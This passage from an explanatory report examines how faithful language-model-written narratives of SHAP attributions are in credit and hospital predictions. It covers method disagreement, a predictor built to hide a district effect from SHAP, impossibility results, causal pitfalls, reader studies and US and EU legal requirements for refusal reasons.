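| Arithmetic audit | Cited features must appear in the text | Only through the stated sizes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
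| SHAP coverage | Yes, by weight | No | No | No | No |
| Language-model grader | Yes, but may err | Depends on the rubric | Yes, but may err | Yes, but may err | Depends on the rubric |
| Prompt rules | No | No | No | No | No |
| Human review | In the texts that someone reads | Same | Same | Same | Same |

None of these checks can verify the reasons an explanation gives for a feature's effect. The extraction model lists these reasons, but the attribution table contains nothing to compare them with.

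### Leaving less to check

A bank or hospital can avoid most of this work by having a program write the sentences. It needs only a fixed template with gaps for the feature, the value, the average, the direction and the size. For the hospital patient, a program could produce this:

> The patient had 3 hospital stays in the past year (average 0.8), which raised the estimate by 11 percentage points. The patient is 58 years old (average 71), which lowered the estimate by 6 percentage points. The patient lives alone, as 30% of patients do, which lowered the estimate by 5 percentage points.

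The order, signs and numbers match the table by construction. Someone has to test the template once, including on unusual cases such as missing values, instead of checking every letter. The program also has no built-in assumptions about living alone, so it reports the surprising sign unchanged and adds no explanation.

The drawback is that the result reads like a table. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' comparison, a language model graded explanations on how well they would help a clinician make sense of the case. It gave the plain text version of the SHAP values 0.270 and NEURON's explanations 0.793. No clinicians took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is easy to believe.

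Some systems combine the two approaches. In NEURON, ordinary code writes the passages about the main features, with their values and effects, and a language model expands them into a longer explanation using background from medical sources and the patient's notes. The language model still added claims that weren't in its input. One small model tested sometimes wrote, contrary to the data, that a patient was on the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine.

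Pan and colleagues instead restricted the reasons that the language model could give when it wrote their training texts. It could explain a contribution only with phrases from a short list, such as "lower socioeconomic status is associated with larger benefits". A program had derived each phrase from the statistical model, so the explanations describe patterns in that model rather than theories about students. The style suffers a little, as when one text says that a school type "lowers the benefit by -0.0463", which literally means an increase.

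In a refusal letter, a lender could use the template's unchanged sentences to state the reasons for the decision and let the language model write only the introduction and the advice. A program could then confirm that the template's sentences appear word for word, without any extraction model. The free text would be short, but it would still need a check for added claims about the applicant.

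## What an explanation that matches its table can still get wrong

All the checks in the previous section assume that the attribution table is correct. A narrative can pass them all and still mislead, because the table may describe the predictor badly or readers may use it to answer a question it doesn't address.

### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-one of them had often seen two explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where, according to one method, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal, while according to another it made refusal less likely.

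The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several models trained on reoffending data and German loan data. For a neural network trained on the reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, possibly because it has 20 features instead of seven. Levels of disagreement were similar for boosted trees and random forests. Four of the six methods need gradients, which trees don't have, so the results for trees presumably compare only LIME and SHAP.

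Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. A gradient measures how fast the output changes near the applicant's values, while a SHAP value compares the applicant with an average. In a linear model, an applicant with exactly average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, even if income has the largest weight.

Practitioners seem to have no good way to choose between explanation methods when the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

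Even within SHAP, the values depend on the comparison group. The next table uses the invented logistic regression for the California applicant again, comparing the applicant first with all applicants and then with those the lender barely approved.

| Feature | Applicant | Average, all | Contribution | Average, just approved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $30,000 | $70,000 | +0.40 | $55,000 | +0.25 |
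| Share of revolving credit in use | 75.3% | 50% | +0.25 | 45% | +0.30 |
| Loan amount | $2,000 | $11,000 | −0.18 | $9,000 | −0.14 |
| Credit score | 680 | 710 | +0.15 | 695 | +0.08 |

A narrator would name low income as the main reason with the first group and high credit use with the second. Both narratives would be faithful to their tables, and both tables describe the predictor correctly.

When features are correlated, the attributions also depend on whether the SHAP values are interventional or conditional. If the data also contained a highest credit score that was always four points above the lowest, and the model still used only the lowest, interventional values would leave the lowest score at +0.15, but conditional values would give each score about +0.08. A short letter based on the conditional values could then omit credit scores, because neither score looks important on its own.

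The same attribution method may give different explanations for the same prediction each time it is run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that the explanation of one confident credit refusal varied substantially across reruns of the same SHAP procedure. The procedures in that study estimate SHAP values from random samples. TreeSHAP computes them exactly for a given set of background rows, so explanations of boosted trees should vary less. However, the interventional version of TreeSHAP can still give different results with a different sample of background rows.

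### Hiding a driver from SHAP

LIME and many versions of SHAP run the predictor on altered rows, many of which could not belong to a real person. A dishonest owner can exploit this by building a predictor that recognises such rows and gives innocuous predictions for them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites several demonstrations that predictors can fool explanation methods, including work by Slack and colleagues from 2020.

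Suppose a table has two pairs of linked columns: the lowest and highest credit scores, which are always four points apart, and monthly and annual income. When both links hold, the predictor returns 1 for applicants from one district and 0 for everyone else. When either link fails, it returns 1 for large loans and 0 for small ones. Both links hold for every real applicant, so only the district affects real decisions.

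Interventional SHAP values combine columns from different people, which usually breaks a link. Suppose half of the applicants live in the district, half want a large loan, the two facts are independent, and no two applicants share a credit score or an income. An applicant from the district who wants a large loan then gets these values:

| Feature | Effect on real decisions | Interventional SHAP value |
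|---|---|---|
| District | Determines the output | +0.23 |
| Loan size | None | +0.27 |
| The four linked columns | None | 0 |

A language model describing the table would name the loan size as the main reason, and its text would pass a check against the table. Conditional SHAP values would resist this trick because they never use rows with impossible combinations of values. They would give the district the full +0.50.

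A bank that wants to understand its own predictor has no reason to do this. The risk is greater for an outside auditor who receives only the attributions. An auditor who could run the predictor on realistic rows that differ only in district would find the effect immediately.

### What a correct SHAP value leaves open

SHAP values also have limits when nobody is trying to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions have the additivity property. It is linear if, for a predictor that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function.

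They then asked whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can tell how the output would respond to a change in that feature, for example whether it would rise or fall. Guessing by coin toss is right in half of the rising cases and half of the falling ones, so the two success rates add up to 1. They proved that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total across all the predictors they considered.

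The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that the baseline includes some people outside the range of changes being considered. It also assumes that the family of possible predictors is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Moderately sized neural networks meet this last condition. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

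The proof keeps the predictor's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes its outputs for people far away until the attribution reaches any chosen value. The same thing can happen with step functions like those in boosted trees. In this invented example, two predictors estimate the probability of default from credit use alone:

| Credit use | Share of applicants | Predictor A | Predictor B |
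|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 40–60% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 60–80% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Above 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average output | | 0.32 | 0.32 |

For an applicant who uses 70% of the available credit, both predictors return 0.40, and credit use has a SHAP value of +0.08 in both. If the applicant pays off enough debt to lower credit use to 50%, predictor A's estimate falls to 0.20 but predictor B's rises to 0.60.

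A sensible lender would not use predictor B. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP values mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and computed attributions for 20 rows. On the tabular data, using SHAP values to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output was about as accurate as random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables. The experiments didn't include boosted trees, so the error rate for a typical credit model remains unknown.

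A defender of SHAP can reply that the +0.08 is correct because it measures only how far this applicant's credit use moves the estimate from the average, and that this amount is the same for both predictors. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that these explanations don't suit their proposed uses in general, but makes a similar allowance for narrow settings in which they have a clear interpretation.

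This reply is sound, but it works better as a defense of the table than of the narrative. The sentence "Compared with the average applicant, your credit use raised the estimate by eight percentage points" is true of both predictors, but many readers would take it to mean "Your estimate would be lower if you used less credit," which is false for predictor B.

A second objection is that Shapley values can be nonzero for features that are irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Take the earlier predictor f = a·b and a borrower with a = 1 and b = 0. The value b = 0 guarantees an output of 0 by itself, so a is irrelevant, but a has a SHAP value of +0.125. The paper proves that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than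 relevant ones, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example where an irrelevant feature has the largest value.

The same reply applies here, because SHAP also counts the order in which a becomes known before b. But an applicant who reads that a raised the estimate would be surprised to learn that, with b = 0, the estimate had to be zero.

Günther and colleagues investigate when an explanation narrows down a predictor's behaviour. They start with all the predictors in some family that give an applicant the same output, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining predictors can classify other people in fewer ways than the original set could. By this standard, SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth.

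The favourable result for shallow trees doesn't automatically carry over to boosted models. These models usually limit the depth of each tree, but the sum of a hundred shallow trees can behave like one very deep tree. The researchers suggest giving people further information with the explanation, such as how stable the predictor's output is. For example, a bank could state how the estimate changes when it alters a feature, which only takes another run of the predictor.

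### Equally accurate predictors with different reasons

A lender usually chooses one predictor from many that would have done about as well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses "Rashomon set" to mean all predictors whose error is within a small margin of the best. Two predictors in this set can give an applicant the same score for different reasons.

Li (2026) demonstrates this in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* with 10,000 simulated credit scores. A linear formula calculates each score from the length of the credit history, the number of inquiries, the number of delinquencies and the share of credit in use. Li trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and computed SHAP values for each. The figures appear to be average absolute contributions in credit-score points, since the first row equals the averages the formula implies.

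| Source of the values | Inquiries | History | Credit use | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

The differences are modest, although Li treats them as a sign of a serious problem. Every model ranks inquiries first and history second. Only the last two features change places, and their true values differ by one point. Averages over many people can hide larger differences for individuals, though, and the models could differ more with correlated features than with the independent ones in this test.

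Other evidence suggests the choice of model can matter more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares neural networks that differ only in random aspects of their training. Networks with similar performance gave noticeably different attributions, and the differences were usually largest when they started from different random weights. Boosted trees don't start from random weights, but developers often train each tree on a random sample of rows and columns, which could have a similar effect.

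A narrative can still be faithful despite these differences, because it has to report the reasons for the prediction made by the bank's own predictor, even if an equally accurate predictor would have led to different ones. But the differences weaken any claim that the reasons are facts about the borrower. They also mean a borrower could get a new main reason after a routine retraining, although nothing about the borrower had changed.

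### From "the model used this" to "change this"

Text explanations often go beyond explaining the model's prediction. They may imply that a feature causes defaults, or that an applicant who changes it will get the loan. Feature attributions support neither claim.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers. Half had made many recent credit inquiries, and half had used most of their available credit, with the two traits independent of each other. Some had lost their jobs, which the lender didn't record. Only job loss affects repayment. Of the borrowers who had lost their jobs, 40% defaulted, compared with 5% of everyone else.

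| Borrowers | Number | Lost their job | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many inquiries and high credit use | 250 | 40% | 19% |
| Many inquiries only | 250 | 40% | 19% |
| High credit use only | 250 | 40% | 19% |
| Neither | 250 | 0% | 5% |

A decision tree trained on these data would learn the last column. It would estimate a risk of 19% for anyone with at least one of the two warning signs and 5% for everyone else, and its average estimate would be 15.5%. For an applicant with both signs, inquiries and credit use each get a SHAP value of +1.75 percentage points. A narrative that named both as reasons for the high estimate would be completely faithful.

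But neither inquiries nor credit use causes defaults. Among people who have lost their jobs, the default rate is 40% regardless of either. An applicant who pays off a credit card with borrowed money is no less likely to default than before.

The advice would fail too. If the lender refuses anyone with an estimate above 10%, an applicant with both signs who reduces only their credit use still gets 19% and is refused again. They would have to change both features to get the loan. That would lower the estimate to 5%, which would be too low if they had lost their job.

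Narrators readily take this step because the people who write their prompts often want helpful text. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt, for instance, required advice on what the person should do next. A bank can test whether such advice would change its own predictor's output by changing the row and running the predictor again. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend this over relying on attributions. Testing a causal claim is much harder because it requires evidence about what happens to borrowers whose circumstances change.

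A list of a model's top features can be misleading even when the model predicts almost perfectly. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) trained XGBoost on two artificial datasets, each with exactly six relevant features after encoding. The model separated the two classes almost perfectly, but the six features with the largest average SHAP values rarely matched the true six. Two related methods that measure importance over the whole dataset found the right six most of the time on the dataset with more balanced outcomes. Getting five of the six right counted as a failure, but a researcher who used the SHAP list to decide what causes machines to fail or borrowers to default would still often have included an irrelevant feature.

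### What readers gain from a narrative

The usual argument for narratives is that people understand prose better than a table of SHAP values. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether narratives help readers make better judgments, using language models rather than people as the readers.

The researchers trained XGBoost to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote narratives for 60 forecasts, using the SHAP values. The same two models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, each of which included judgments made with and without narratives. In the comparisons below, the readers had the SHAP values of the forecast they were judging, with or without a narrative.

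In the first experiment, the readers estimated whether a forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. The second repeated this task and added a placebo, a narrative about a different week. In the third, the researchers changed the three most influential features, and the readers predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. In the fourth, the readers studied five earlier forecasts, with or without narratives, before estimating the error of a new one. In the fifth, the researchers corrupted the inputs for half of the forecasts, and the readers judged whether a forecast was reliable.

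| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Estimate the error, with placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| 3. Predict the effect of changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Estimate the error after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Judge reliability, normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5. Judge reliability, corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

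None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant, but 60 forecasts are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from narratives, and accuracy was slightly higher with them in three of the four. The readers scored 41.7% in the first experiment and 45.0% in the second with what appears to be the same task and information, so differences of a few points mean little.

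In the placebo test, readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The average was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo, a narrative about the wrong week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. The results suggest this but don't establish it, because the increase from the placebo just missed statistical significance and the study was too small to show that the two kinds of narrative had equal effects.

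The strongest and most worrying result is for corrupted inputs, where the researchers had made past consumption too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. XGBoost produced forecasts from these false figures, and the narrators described the SHAP attributions as if they made sense. With these narratives, readers recognised only half as many of the bad forecasts as without them. They also accepted slightly more of the good ones, so the narratives seem to have made them more trusting in general. Checking the narratives against the attribution table wouldn't have helped, because the table correctly showed how the predictor had used the false inputs.

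Language models are a questionable substitute for the people who would read such texts. They can easily read a table of SHAP values, so a prose version adds little for them, while a loan applicant might learn nothing from the table alone. The two models used as readers had also written half of the narratives. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would reassure people even more easily, but their experiments can't show this. The forecasts concerned one household, and the results may not apply to credit or medicine.

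Studies with people have had mixed results. According to Lukassen and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept more wrong AI recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and machine. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, in which people made less accurate decisions with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. Neither study tested narratives written by language models.

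The best-known evidence for narratives comes from *Tell me a story!* by Martens and colleagues (2025). More than 90% of the members of the public in their survey found narratives based on SHAP values convincing. In a credit-scoring test, people who read the narratives answered more comprehension questions correctly than people who saw only the SHAP values.

These findings are compatible. Narratives may well help people understand what an attribution contains, which helps an applicant who can't read a chart. But how convincing readers find a narrative is a measure of its plausibility, and understanding an explanation doesn't enable them to notice that the prediction behind it is wrong. A trial in which loan officers or doctors decide real cases, some with deliberately faulty inputs, would be much better evidence than either kind of study.

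### What US law requires of a refusal

US law requires lenders to give faithful reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to a statement of reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states that these reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

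The bureau has since withdrawn that circular, but not the requirements it quoted. It had also told lenders in an earlier circular that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, mainly to issue less guidance and reduce the burden on firms (Federal Register, 2025). Its notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

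The act and the regulation remain in force. PYMNTS reported in April 2026 that the bureau had published a final rule on Regulation B, unchanged from its proposal. The proposal covered discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, not the reasons given in refusal letters. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a trade column, Liput (2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that again holds lenders responsible for explaining complex models. One column is weak evidence of a change in policy, particularly as the description also fits the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, but the legal duty is the same either way.

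A SHAP ranking can help a lender meet this duty but isn't enough by itself. Geng and colleagues say that SHAP outputs in general also need governance, validation and compliance controls. A ranking by absolute size includes features that helped the applicant, so the lender has to remove those first. Conditional SHAP values are a poor choice because they can assign a nonzero value to a feature that the predictor never used. The decision may also depend on more than the score. If a separate rule rejected the applicant for being under 18, no attribution of the score would contain the actual reason.

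The official commentary on Regulation B gives lenders some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. They may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. The table for the California applicant uses these same two comparison groups, and income came first with one while credit use came first with the other. So the law allows some of the disagreement between methods, provided that each reason describes something the lender actually scored.

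Under the commentary, lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, which is the riskiest part of a narrative. A narrator's theory about low balances and financial cushions could introduce an error without meeting any requirement. An unaided explainer is unsuitable for these letters because it would name the factors lenders usually consider instead of the ones this lender considered.

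### What EU law requires

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people subject to such automated decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The court held that the company must explain, in an understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula or algorithm isn't enough.

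The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A SHAP ranking doesn't provide that information, as predictors A and B show, and most applicants would find a table of SHAP values alone hard to understand. A lender would do better to run the predictor on changed versions of the applicant's row and report the results, together with the main factors in plain words.

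Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

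It is less clear when applicants can use this right. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On that reading, the right already exists. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so a lender could argue that Article 86 does not cover any system until December 2027.

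A SHAP ranking would cover at most part of what Article 86 requires. It can help identify the main elements of a decision that depends on the score, but it doesn't show the system's role in that decision, such as whether the score was applied automatically or a loan officer could overrule it. A language model that sees only the attribution table can't supply that information, so the lender has to add it from its own procedures.
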